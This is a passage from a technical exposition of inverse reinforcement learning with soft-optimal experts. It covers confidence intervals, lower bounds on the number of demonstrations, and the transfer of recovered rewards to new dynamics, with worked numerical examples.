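where ψ is the true value and ψ̂ the estimate. Since χ averages to zero, the central limit theorem gives a normal distribution with variance Var(χ)/n. The learner computes each trajectory's contribution, takes the standard deviation and forms the interval.

Different estimators of the same quantity can have different influence functions. The one with the smallest variance is the efficient influence function. Van der Laan and colleagues derive it for policy values and other smooth functions of log π and P, and prove that their estimator has this influence function, which makes the estimator semiparametrically efficient. An estimator is regular if its large-sample behavior is stable under small changes to the true distribution. No regular estimator can have a lower variance than theirs unless it relies on further assumptions about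 the reward, the policy or the dynamics.

Some targets need more correction terms. If the target is how a soft-optimal agent would behave after an action is removed, the policy being evaluated also depends on the estimates, which adds a third source of first-order error. If the target is an average of a normalized reward, the learner must first compute the same reference-policy Q-function that GenPQR uses, and then correct for errors in that function too.

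A normalization also allows confidence intervals for coefficients like those in Rust's model. Van der Laan and colleagues define a coefficient as part of the best linear approximation to the normalized reward, so it has a clear meaning even if the true reward isn't linear.

The method provides confidence intervals only for features of the reward that satisfy the smoothness condition, such as the average reward of an action over all starting states. With continuous states, the reward at one exact state fails this condition because it is not an average over the data, and the error in estimating it generally falls more slowly than 1/√n.

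### Conditions for valid intervals

The error in log π̂ has to fall faster than n^(−1/4), so that its square is negligible next to 1/√n. The neural-network rate of Belomestny and colleagues meets this condition only if the smoothness β of the Q-functions exceeds half the state dimension. With β = 2, the rate is fast enough only for states with fewer than four dimensions.

The remaining first-stage errors matter only through their products, so a poor estimate of the occupancy ratio is acceptable if Q̂ is accurate enough to compensate, and vice versa.

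The theorems also require positive lower bounds on the action probabilities and on how often each region of the state space appears in the data. Otherwise the ratios in the corrections can be arbitrarily large. The transition densities must also have a positive lower bound, so every state must be able to follow every other in a single step. Few real problems satisfy this. In one of van der Laan and colleagues' applications, for example, the state includes the day of an illness, which can only advance by one. The two corrections for a fixed policy never divide by a transition density, so the assumption about transitions is probably stronger than necessary for a fixed policy.

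The learner must also know γ, which can be hard to learn from choices. For example, Rust concluded that bus-engine data "clearly reject" γ = 0 in favor of 0.9999, but Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, notes that the test's p-value was 0.053, just above the conventional 5% threshold.

### Rare actions and wide intervals

In the two-action example, the estimated reward gap has variance λ²/(n·p(1−p)), where p is the probability of the worse action, so the 95% interval extends 1.96λ/√(n·p(1−p)) on each side. For 10,000 visits and λ = 1:

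| True gap | Probability of the worse action | Expected choices of it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2,689 | ± 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 67 | ± 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.00091 | 9 | ± 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.5 | ± 2.9 |

For small p, the width is proportional to 1/√p, so an action that is 100 times rarer has an interval ten times as wide. If p equals the smallest value that bounded rewards allow, the width grows like exp(R/(2λ(1−γ))), which is again exponential in the horizon.

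The last row is unreliable because the learner usually won't see the worse action at all. The third row is also doubtful, because nine observations are few for a normal approximation. Large-sample theory needs many observations of the rare action, and a large n doesn't guarantee that.

Debiasing can't narrow these intervals because λ²/(p(1−p)) is already the efficiency bound for this example. Narrowing them requires an additional assumption, such as a linear reward that makes choices between common actions informative about rare ones.

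If two policies take the worse action with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the confidence interval for their difference in value is the interval for the gap multiplied by |x₁ − x₂|/(1−γ). At a gap of 5 and γ = 0.9, policies that always and never take the worse action differ in value by 50 ± 2.4, while policies that take it 1% and 2% of the time differ by 0.5 ± 0.024. With several states, the variance also depends on the square of the occupancy ratio, which is a state's share of the new policy's discounted time divided by its share of the data. A state with 0.1% of the data but 10% of the discounted time adds 10 to the average squared ratio, which would be 1 across all states if the two distributions matched.

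### Doctor visits and sterilization

Van der Laan and colleagues reanalyze two classic data sets. The first covers 731 episodes of acute illness among employed American men in 1987. On each day of illness, a man chooses whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The second covers 2,104 couples choosing between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilization. For the first group, the counterfactual rules out doctor visits during the first three days. For the second, it removes sterilization. With 95% intervals in brackets, the estimated effects are:

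| Effect of the restriction | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted doctor visits | −0.225 [−0.251, −0.198] | −0.232 [−0.263, −0.200] |
| Reward value, illness data | 0.383 [0.310, 0.455] | 0.409 [0.285, 0.533] |
| Discounted births | −0.006 [−0.018, 0.006] | −0.007 [−0.026, 0.012] |
| Reward value, fertility data | 0.352 [0.307, 0.396] | 0.441 [0.370, 0.513] |

Births hardly change because most couples who would have chosen sterilization switch to temporary contraception. This prediction relies on assumptions about couples the data don't contain, because sterilized couples leave the sample, whereas in the counterfactual they remain fertile for years.

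As in the two-action example, these values leave out the entropy bonus, so the positive effects don't mean that people benefit from losing an option. In the economists' version of the model, the bonus is the average of the unobserved shocks to the chosen actions, such as feeling much worse on a particular day than the records show. A soft-optimal agent can't increase its total of reward and bonus by giving up an option, so the bonus must fall by at least as much as the reward rises.

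Fixing the level of the reward makes the results less precise and more dependent on γ. When the reward for working without seeing a doctor is set to zero, the interval for the restricted policy's value at γ = 0.99 is 0.91 wide, compared with 0.25 for the difference in the table. The normalized reward for staying home without seeing a doctor on the first day changes sign, from −0.41 [−0.57, −0.24] at γ = 0 to 0.86 [0.35, 1.37] at γ = 0.99. Each interval is computed as if its γ were correct, so neither covers the uncertainty about γ.

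### Questions that need a representative

If all compatible rewards give the same answer to a question, a learner can answer it without choosing among them. These rewards agree on differences in policy value. They also agree on how the agent would behave with fewer actions or at a different temperature, because shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state equally. All of this holds only if the dynamics and γ stay the same.

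The level of a policy's value depends on which compatible reward is chosen as the representative, as do the immediate reward of an action and comparisons under another discount factor or changed dynamics. Suppose action a leads to state G and action b leads to state B, the agent stays in whichever state it reaches, and the expert chooses each action half the time. One compatible reward is zero everywhere. Another gives 1 per step in G and −9 for taking a, which cancel exactly at γ = 0.9. If the dynamics change so that b also leads to G, then at λ = 1 an agent with the first reward still picks b half the time, while an agent with the second picks it 99.99% of the time. The learner cannot determine which will happen from any amount of data from the old environment.

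The pseudo-reward doesn't solve this problem, although the theory still produces an interval. One target that van der Laan and colleagues list is the value of an agent that optimizes log π under known new dynamics. If the actions and temperature are unchanged, that agent keeps playing the old policy. A valid interval for its value therefore estimates how well the old policy does under the new dynamics, not how well the expert would do after adapting.

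If the true reward satisfies a known normalization, the learner can recover it and predict behavior under the new dynamics. Otherwise, the confidence interval centers on the wrong value and narrows as data accumulate. In 1993, Hotz and Miller described the alternative of finding a second agent whose observed behavior already matches what the first would do under the new conditions.

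## Lower bounds on the number of demonstrations

A lower bound shows whether a better estimator could avoid the large sample counts in the earlier sections. The efficiency bound in the previous section is a lower bound, but it applies only to regular estimators in the limit of large samples. The two-point argument below applies to every estimator at any finite sample size.

### Two rewards that produce nearly the same data

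If two rewards are 2ε apart, no estimate can be less than ε from both. A learner whose estimate is always less than ε from the truth can therefore tell which of the two rewards the expert has. If experts with these two rewards behave too similarly for any test to separate them, no estimator can be that accurate for both.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the data distributions under the two rewards makes "too similarly" precise. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least ½exp(−D). A learner that fails with probability at most δ under either reward therefore needs D to be at least log(1/(4δ)), which is 1.61 for δ = 0.05. The expert chooses independently at each visit to a state, so the divergence after n visits is n times the divergence of one visit.

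In the example with one state and two actions, compare the reward gaps g − ε and g + ε, and let p be the probability of the worse action at gap g. The two experts' log-odds differ by 2ε/λ. For small differences, the divergence per visit is half the square of that difference times p(1−p), or 2p(1−p)ε²/λ². The learner therefore needs about

n ≥ λ² log(1/(4δ)) / (2p(1−p)ε²)

visits. For λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this compares with the log-ratio of observed frequencies as follows:

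| True gap | Visits any estimator needs | Visits the log-ratio estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 58,000 |
| 10 | 1.8 million | 8.5 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of 4.8 at every gap, mostly because the inequality is loose. In large samples, the best test between the two gaps needs 3.4 times the number in the middle column. Any estimator therefore needs at least about 70% of the visits that simple counting requires.

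### An exponential worst case

With rewards between 0 and R, the probability of an action can be as low as about exp(−R/(λ(1−γ))), and the number of visits required then grows exponentially in R/(λ(1−γ)). The following example, which is a direct calculation rather than a published theorem, makes this precise.

From a start state, action b gives reward R and leads to a state that gives R at every later step. Actions a and a′ both lead to a single state where the reward is always zero. One of these two actions also gives an immediate reward of 2ε, and the learner knows everything except which one. Since a and a′ lead to the same state, potential shaping changes their rewards by the same amount and can't remove the difference between them. The two candidate rewards are therefore 2ε apart in quotient distance. An example with only a and b would give a weaker bound, because these actions lead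 to different states and shaping could shrink the distance by a factor of 1−γ.

Under both rewards, the expert takes b equally often, so only its rare choices of a or a′ carry information. If p is the probability of each rare action, the divergence per visit is about 4pε²/λ² for small ε. Since p is at most exp(−R/(λ(1−γ))), every estimator needs about

n ≥ λ² log(1/(4δ)) · exp(R/(λ(1−γ))) / (4ε²)

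visits to the start state. With R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the exact divergence gives:

| Temperature λ | Discount factor γ | Probability of each rare action | Visits any estimator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 19,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 billion |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 18 billion |

In the first row, nearly all of the cost comes from the factor λ², because the expert's choices barely depend on the reward.

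The earlier upper bound for the whole feasible set is about λ² log(SA/δ)/(αε²) expert actions in each state, where α is the probability floor. The example shows that its dependence on λ, α and ε can't be improved in the worst case. A simulator of the environment wouldn't reduce the number of expert actions needed, since the learner in the example already knows the dynamics.

However, this bound applies only if the learner has to be accurate for every action. In the expert-weighted norm, the two rewards in the second row are only about 0.002 apart, so a learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 in that norm doesn't have to distinguish them. In the two-action example, rewards at expert-weighted distance x produce a divergence of about nx²/(2λ²) after n visits, whatever the gap. A squared error of order λ²/n is therefore unavoidable in this norm, but it doesn't grow as the worse action becomes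 rarer.

### Smooth rewards over continuous states

With many states, the learner faces many such two-point problems at once, and the errors add up. Theorem 4.10 of Belomestny and colleagues applies this idea to states in the d-dimensional unit cube.

The theorem describes each expert by a function g(s,a). For every action, g has smoothness β and Hölder norm at most K, and its values sum to zero over the actions in each state. The expert's policy π_g is the softmax of g/λ, and the reward to recover is

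λ log π_g + f₀ − γPf₀,

where the shaping function f₀ is bounded and the same for every expert in the class. The density of the next state must lie between two positive constants, whatever the current state and action, and the density of the initial state must be bounded. Then, for N large enough, every estimator has an expected squared error of at least

c · K^(2d/(2β+d)) · (λ²|A|/N)^(2β/(2β+d))

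for some expert in the class. The error is in the expert-weighted norm, and the constant c depends on d, β and the density bounds.

The proof divides the cube into cells of width h and groups the actions into pairs. For each cell and pair, a hidden switch determines whether g contains a smooth bump there, which raises g for one action and lowers it for the other. The smoothness condition limits the bump's height to about Kh^β. The expert spends about h^d of its time in each cell and takes each action in the pair with probability about 1/|A|. Flipping one switch therefore produces a divergence of order NK²h^(2β+d)/(|A|λ²) between the distributions of the whole run. The transition law cancels out because it doesn't depend on the switches.

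Belomestny and colleagues choose h so that this divergence is at most 1/8. For any estimator, there is then a setting of the switches for which it gets a constant fraction of them wrong on average. The resulting squared error is of order K²h^(2β), which is the rate in the theorem. So no estimator can avoid the slow convergence for high-dimensional states described earlier.

Their upper bound for the least-squares reward has the same exponents for K, λ, |A| and N as the lower bound, but it also contains powers of log N and of the mixing time τ_mix. The lower bound can't show whether slow mixing makes the problem harder, because its density condition forces the chain to mix quickly. For example, if the density is at least 0.1 everywhere, the mixing time is at most 14 steps.

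The two theorems also concern different targets. The least-squares reward uses a shaping function that depends on the expert's policy, whereas the other target uses a fixed shaping function f₀. The upper bound extends to the fixed-shaping target if the learner knows P, because the learner can then report λ log π̂ + f₀ − γPf₀. The error of this estimate is λ(log π̂ − log π_g), and the proof of the upper bound already bounds this error before the projection. The rate for this family is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors for fixed K, λ and number of actions.

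The lower bound extends easily to the least-squares reward if actions don't affect the next state. Shaping then adds the same amount to every action's reward in a state, so subtracting the average over actions recovers g from either target, and the same proof applies. If actions do affect the next state, shaping may absorb part of the bumps, and Theorem 4.10 doesn't cover the least-squares reward.

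Nor does the theorem address rare actions. The bumps in its proof are never higher than λ/2, so every action keeps a probability of at least 1/(e|A|). The required sample size is

N₀ = |A| · max((K/λ)^(d/β), (λ/K)²),

which is 400,000 for four actions, K = 1, λ = 0.1, d = 10 and β = 2. When K is larger than λ, the lower bound on the squared error at N₀ is of order λ², and it gets no larger for smaller samples. It therefore becomes weak at low temperature, but this reflects the nearly uniform policies in the construction and doesn't mean that nearly deterministic experts are easy to learn from.

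### Linear rewards

For rewards that are linear in d known features, Theorem 4.5 in the 2026 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a local lower bound. Choose any weights θ₀ at which the Hessian M is positive definite, and any neighborhood of θ₀, however small. Once the number n of trajectories is large enough, every estimator θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ‖²_M ≥ cλd/n with probability at least ½

for some true weights θ in that neighborhood, with M evaluated at θ. Knowing roughly where the weights lie therefore doesn't improve the rate.

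The proof obtains the factor d by placing at least 8^d candidate weight vectors in a small ellipsoid around θ₀, whereas comparing only two would give λ/n. Identifying one of these candidates takes at least 3d bits. The proof shrinks the ellipsoid as n grows so that the n trajectories provide at most d/4 bits on average. Fano's inequality, which bounds the accuracy of any guess from limited information, then implies that every learner picks the wrong candidate with probability at least 7/12 on average.

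If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in the class, so that d⋆ = λd, the lower bound matches the upper bound in Theorem 4.4 up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are far apart. The lower bound's proof gives c ≈ 0.000145, while the upper bound's proof gives an error of about 14λd/n at the same probability of one half. Under classical theory, the average squared error in large samples is λd/n. The two theorems therefore establish how the error depends on n, d and λ, but a learner can't use them to choose a sample size.

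The upper and lower bounds may not match when transitions are random. They differ by a factor of 99 in the earlier prize example. The lower bound has the right order there because maximum likelihood reaches it in large samples.

The Hessian norm also obscures how many demonstrations are needed to learn the rewards of rare actions. In the two-action example, M is p(1−p)/λ, so a squared error of cλ/n in that norm is a squared error of cλ²/(n·p(1−p)) in the gap, which matches the two-point bound up to a constant. A linear model avoids needing exponentially many demonstrations only if its features tie the rewards of rare actions to choices the expert makes often.

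### Dynamics that the learner also has to estimate

The bounds so far keep the transition law fixed, so they hold even for a learner that knows it. They also hold for a learner that doesn't know it, but they don't show how much more data that learner needs.

A two-point calculation gives part of the answer. Take the earlier example with states G and B, but let G pay R per step. The learner knows every reward except the immediate reward of a. Suppose that a leads to G with probability either ½ + η or ½ − η. Since the expert takes a and b equally often in both cases, the reward of a must offset the difference in future value, so it differs between the cases by 2γηR/(1−γ). The expert's choices are identical, and only the observed next states can separate the two cases, with a divergence of about 8η² per transition. Setting the difference in reward to 2ε shows that the learner needs at least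 about

γ²R² log(1/(4δ)) / (8(1−γ)²ε²)

transitions from a. With R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,600 at γ = 0.9 and 197,000 at γ = 0.99.

If demonstrations are the only source of transitions, rare actions raise this number too. An expert that takes a with probability 0.01 takes it once every 100 visits to the state on average, so collecting 1,600 transitions from a requires about 160,000 visits.

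A learner that has to estimate both the policy and the dynamics can face either kind of hard problem, so in the worst case it needs at least the larger of the two sample counts. If V is known, the earlier upper bound adds the two errors, so estimating both together requires few more samples than the two tasks do separately. For a reward normalized by a reference action, the earlier error factor of 2/(1−γ) multiplies the sample count by up to 4/(1−γ)². The two-point calculation doesn't show whether this increase is necessary.

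Several published lower bounds treat the dynamics as unknown, but they assume experts without an entropy bonus. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves its bound for a learner with a generative model and notes that a standard construction extends it to a learner that can only collect trajectories. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* gives a bound of order S²A/((1−γ)²ε²) for a learner that also observes sub-optimal experts, so the S²A growth remains in the worst case even with the extra experts. Komanduru and Honorio's bound of order S log S, from *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), applies when the learner estimates the transition probabilities from observed trajectories, which is close to learning from demonstrations alone. None of the three bounds accounts for the samples needed to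 estimate a soft-optimal expert's action probabilities.

A learner that can change the dynamics may avoid the exponential worst case. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates, and extend confidence sets with the 1/n rate to environments chosen based on earlier data. In the example with b, a and a′, suppose the learner could make all three actions lead to the same state. At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert would then take each of the formerly rare actions at least 20% of the time, and the two-point bound would fall from 800,000 visits to 180.

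## From reward error to performance in a new environment

People usually recover a reward so that they can use it under other dynamics, and accuracy up to potential shaping doesn't guarantee that this will work. Suppose the learner recovers r̂ = r + V − γPV. Under the old transition law P, this reward produces exactly the expert's policy. Under a new law P′, the same reward equals

r̂ = r + (V − γP′V) + γ(P′−P)V.

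The term in parentheses is shaping under P′, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the last term changes the agent's objective. The same term appeared earlier, when the learner misestimated P. Here the change from P to P′ is deliberate and can be large, and knowing P′ exactly doesn't help, because demonstrations under P don't identify V.

### How much a reward error costs

Let the loss in an environment be the true reward plus entropy bonus that an agent forgoes by optimizing r̂ instead of r. Let d′ be the maximum-norm quotient distance between r and r̂ under that environment's dynamics. Changing every reward by at most d′ changes the value of any policy by at most d′/(1−γ), so the loss is at most 2d′/(1−γ). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove this for any regularizer.

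For small errors, the entropy bonus gives a tighter bound. As derived earlier, the loss equals λ times the expected discounted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two policies. The Q-values differ by at most d′/(1−γ), and the divergence between two softmax policies is at most half the square of the largest change in Q/λ. The loss is therefore at most d′²/(2λ(1−γ)³). At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is the smaller of the two when d′ is below 0.04.

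Proposition 3.4 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extends the divergence formula to other regularizers. Write μ for the discounted frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair, and h(μ) for the negative of its entropy bonus. If μ′ is optimal for a reward r′, a policy with frequencies μ has a loss under r′ of

h(μ) − h(μ′) − ⟨∇h(μ′), μ − μ′⟩.

This is a Bregman divergence, the gap at μ between a convex function and its tangent at μ′. The proof uses the fact that r′ and ∇h(μ′) differ only by shaping, which adds the same amount to the value of every policy. For the usual entropy, ∇h(μ′) is λ log π′, and the formula reduces to the Kullback–Leibler version. The proposition assumes that every policy visits every state and that the regularizer's gradient becomes infinite as any action's probability goes to zero.

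### Two experts and a reward with the wrong sign

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics reduces the ambiguity. If two rewards fit both experts, their difference must be a shaping term under both transition laws. Constants always meet this condition, but adding a constant to the reward never affects behavior. If only constants meet it, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward transfers to every environment.

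Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Rolland and colleagues (2022) with an equivalent test, which requires the matrix [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] to have rank 2|S| − 1. Here P⁰ and P¹ are the two experts' transition laws, and E copies a function of the state to all actions. The test assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 3.3, the experts pass the test, but a learner with slightly inaccurate policies can recover the negative of the true reward.

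The example has states 0 and 1, actions 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and a uniformly random starting state. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every positive β.

Actions have no effect in the first environment, so an agent chooses its actions uniformly at random whether it likes or dislikes state 1. The first expert is therefore exactly optimal for the negated reward. In the second environment with β = 0.05, state 1 is worth 1.023 more than state 0, and action 0 in state 0 lowers the expected future value by 0.9 × 0.05 × 1.023, or 0.046. The expert takes that action 48.8% of the time, while an agent with the negated reward would take it 51.2% of the time. The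 second expert's loss under the negated reward is only 0.003.

In the third environment, action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there, and every other choice leads to state 1, which the agent then never leaves. The two agents now behave very differently:

| Starting in state 0 | True reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving at each step | 79% | 4.1% |
| True reward plus entropy bonus | 15.48 | 5.85 |

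The loss is 9.63 from state 0 and zero from state 1, where both agents choose actions uniformly, so it averages 4.81. In the paper's formula for the third law, action 0 instead moves the agent from state 1 back to state 0, which would give a loss of about 1.14. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's reported loss of 4.81 and reward distance of 1.51 both match the version described here.

### Principal angles

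The rank condition either holds or fails, but the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how different the two shaping spaces are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. To compute the angles, the learner forms matrices A and B whose columns are orthonormal bases for the two spaces. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles.

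The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and it measures how well two experts together determine the reward. The largest angle measures how badly a reward learned under one law can fail under the other.

In Example 3.3, each shaping space has only one direction left after removing constants. For the first environment, this direction is a reward of 1 in state 0. The second environment's direction is the same except that action 0 in state 0 has reward 1 − 0.9β. The true and recovered rewards differ by 2 in state 1, which up to a constant is a vector of length 2 along the first direction. Their Euclidean quotient distance in another environment is therefore 2 times the sine of the angle between the first direction and that environment's shaping space. At β = 0.05, the angle is 1.9° and the distance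 is 0.065 for the second environment. For the third, the angle is 49° and the distance is 1.51.

The two-point argument from the section on lower bounds gives the number of visits to state 0 in the second environment that a learner needs to reject the negated reward with an error probability of at most 5%:

| β | Second principal angle | Second expert's loss under the negated reward | Visits needed |
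|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.18° | 0.00003 | 158,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.9° | 0.003 | 1,500 |
| 0.75 | 36° | 1.8 | 4 |

The loss in the third environment is 4.81 in every row. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in the third column by a multiple of β, but for small β it is roughly proportional to β².

### A guarantee from two sufficiently different experts

Suppose the recovered reward is within a distance x of the true one in each expert's quotient space. In two dimensions, each expert's condition confines the reward error to a strip of half-width x, and the strips cross at the angle θ₂ between the shaping directions. The farthest corner of the overlap is x/sin(θ₂/2) from the center. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same bound holds in any dimension, where θ₂ is the second principal angle. In the example with β = 0.05, the bound on the distance is 4.0 up to constants, and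 the actual distance is 2.

To turn this into a statement about losses, they show that the loss lies between σ/2 and 1/(2c) times the squared Euclidean quotient distance. Here c = λν(1−γ)², where ν is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. If rewards are at most R in absolute value and no two candidate rewards are more than D apart in Euclidean distance, with D > λ, they can take

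σ = ν·exp(−2R/(λ(1−γ))) / (2D|S||A|^(2+1/(1−γ))).

Theorem 3.10 combines the two steps. If each expert's loss under the recovered reward is at most ε̂, then in every environment that satisfies the same visit condition, an agent with this reward has a loss of at most

ε̂ / (cσ·sin²(θ₂/2)).

The theorem's constants are very large. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, D is 4 and ν is 0.05, and the theorem multiplies ε̂ by 2.5 × 10¹⁸ even at θ₂ = 90°. The higher probability floor derived earlier would remove a factor of |A|^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 here.

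The exponential factor comes from rare actions, and such factors can occur. In the earlier example with b, a and a′, the expert takes a and a′ so rarely that confusing their rewards barely lowers its performance. At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the same confusion lowers performance about 4,700 times as much in a new environment where all three actions lead to the same state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyze Tsallis entropy, a different bonus under which the probability of a bad action falls as the inverse square of its disadvantage instead of exponentially. Their constant grows polynomially in the horizon under this bonus, and is 3.5 × 10¹² for the two-state example at 90°. Using Tsallis entropy helps only if the expert really behaves that way, because the regularizer is part of the model of the expert.

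With more than two experts, the theorem uses only the pair with the largest second angle, so it can miss information that only the whole group provides. For example, three shaping spaces can have only constants in common even though every pair also shares a nonconstant direction. Every second angle is then zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, although the three experts together determine the reward up to a constant.

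### Small changes of dynamics after one expert

With only one expert, transfer to an arbitrary environment is impossible unless the learner restricts the class of rewards, for example to rewards that depend only on the state. Theorem 3.11 instead covers new environments close to the expert's. If the expert's loss under the recovered reward is at most ε̂, the loss under a new law P is at most

(2/c) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max },

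where θ_max is the largest principal angle between P and the expert's law. Both losses are averages per step here, meaning discounted totals multiplied by 1−γ.

More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the part of the reward that demonstrations in the expert's environment cannot determine. The sine of θ_max is at most γ√(|S|/|A|)/(1−γ) times the spectral norm of the difference between the two transition laws, so the second term stays small if the change in dynamics is small enough. A similar inequality bounds the error in the principal angles when a learner computes them from estimated dynamics.

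The negated reward from Example 3.3 transfers well to one environment and badly to another. Suppose the learner sees only the first expert, whose behavior this reward fits perfectly. In the second environment with β = 0.05, at an angle of 1.9°, an agent with the negated reward has a discounted loss of 0.003. In the third, at 49°, its loss is 4.81. So a successful test in a similar environment doesn't establish that the reward is right. The theorem's bound is too loose to explain the success in the second environment, since it allows a loss of 68 per step and the actual loss is 0.0003 per step.

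According to Villin and colleagues, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove finite-sample guarantees for transfer from one source environment to a given target if the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target.

### An algorithm with a demonstration count

Both theorems start from a reward under which the experts have a small loss. Theorem 4.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a way to find one. The algorithm searches rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and it repeats three steps:

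1. Find a nearly soft-optimal policy for the current reward in each of the K environments, using any PAC method for the forward problem.
2. Simulate these policies and compare how often they and the experts visit each state-action pair.
3. Raise the reward where the experts go more often, lower it where they go less often, and project the result back onto the allowed set.

The output is the average reward over all rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every expert's per-step loss under it is at most ε̂ if the learner has on the order of

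K log(|S||A|/δ)/ε̂²

demonstrations from each expert, each of length at least of order log(K/ε̂)/log(1/γ). The algorithm needs on the order of K²/ε̂² rounds, and the forward solver has to be accurate to order ε̂/K in each.

Together with Theorem 3.10, this gives a complete guarantee from demonstrations to performance in a new environment. To keep the final loss below ε, the learner has to set ε̂ to ε·cσ·sin²(θ₂/2), so the required number of demonstrations grows like 1/(ε² sin⁴(θ₂/2)). Halving a small angle then multiplies this requirement by 16, but multiplies the number of visits in the table above by only 4. The requirement grows faster because the loss in Theorem 4.1 falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If it fell like 1/n, as it does for linear rewards under the conditions described earlier, the requirement would grow like 1/(ε sin²(θ₂/2)), in line with the table.

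### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If the experts' environments determine how well a reward transfers, a learner that can choose them should pick informative ones. Villin and colleagues study a learner that, in each of n rounds, picks an environment from a finite set and observes m demonstrations there. It aims to minimize the largest loss over the whole set. The reward is linear in known features, the horizon is finite, and the learner knows the temperature and the dynamics of every environment.

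The method uses the Hessian M from the section on linear rewards. M measures how strongly a change in the weights affects behavior. Each environment has its own M, and the sum of these Hessians over the environments visited so far represents the information already collected. For each direction in weight space, the method compares the information that one more round in a candidate environment would provide with the information already collected in that direction. The environment's information gain is the largest ratio of the first to the second. A large gain means that behavior in that environment depends on a combination of weights the learner knows little about.

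A two-step version of Example 3.3 shows how much the information in a demonstration can vary between environments. Let λ = 1, let the agent start in state 0, and let the reward of state 1 be the only unknown, with a true value of 1. In the third environment, the first action decides whether the agent reaches state 1, and one demonstration provides 0.197 units of information. In the second environment with β = 0.05, the action changes the probability of reaching state 1 by only 0.05, and one demonstration provides 0.0006 units. A learner that uses the actions efficiently therefore needs about 315 demonstrations in the second environment to get as much information as from one in the third. The first environment provides no information.

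The learner can't compute the gains exactly, because the Hessians depend on the unknown weights. It therefore starts with a warm-up phase, visiting all environments in turn. After that, it estimates the weights by minimizing the min-max loss and always visits the environment with the largest estimated gain. Before fitting, it removes the feature directions that each environment can't identify, so sampling noise along them doesn't affect the estimate.

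The proof first shows that the loss in any available environment is at most its information gain times the squared radius of a confidence region for the weights. Visiting the environment with the largest gain reduces its gain and that of every environment that depends on the same directions. Theorem 3.6 concludes that, if the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and m is not too large, the loss in every available environment is at most of order

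d⋆d_U/(nm),

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the environments can jointly identify, and d⋆ is an effective dimension like the one in the section on linear rewards. Under deterministic dynamics, d⋆ = λd_U.

The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead cycled through all environments and only one were informative, the same analysis would give a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. With 100 environments and 5 identifiable directions, choosing environments actively improves the bound by a factor of 20.

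The guarantee is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, d⋆ takes the worst value over all available environments, including those the learner would never choose. In the two-step example, d⋆ is 1 if only the third environment is available. Adding the second environment raises d⋆ to about 319, because outcomes there depend mostly on chance and the min-max loss is sensitive to that noise. A learner could avoid this by dropping such environments before it starts.

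The warm-up requirement is the other weakness. With only the third environment available, one demonstration per round and δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds only after about 240,000 demonstrations, while about 510 are enough to estimate the reward with a standard error of 0.1. Villin and colleagues call the warm-up condition conservative and choose its length by hand in their experiments. They also describe a version that uses the Hessians of a uniformly random policy to plan all visits in advance.

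For an environment outside the set, Theorem 3.7 adds an error of order B²g, where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and g is the most information that the new environment contains about any direction that no available environment can identify. g plays the same role as the angle term in Theorem 3.11, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't reduce it. Unlike Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorems, these results don't require every policy to visit every state.

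### Averaging over the feasible set

A learner that can't obtain demonstrations from other environments needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. It could take any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it transfers, or choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, which is generally hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes minimizing the average loss. Since a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning with the average reward, or centroid.

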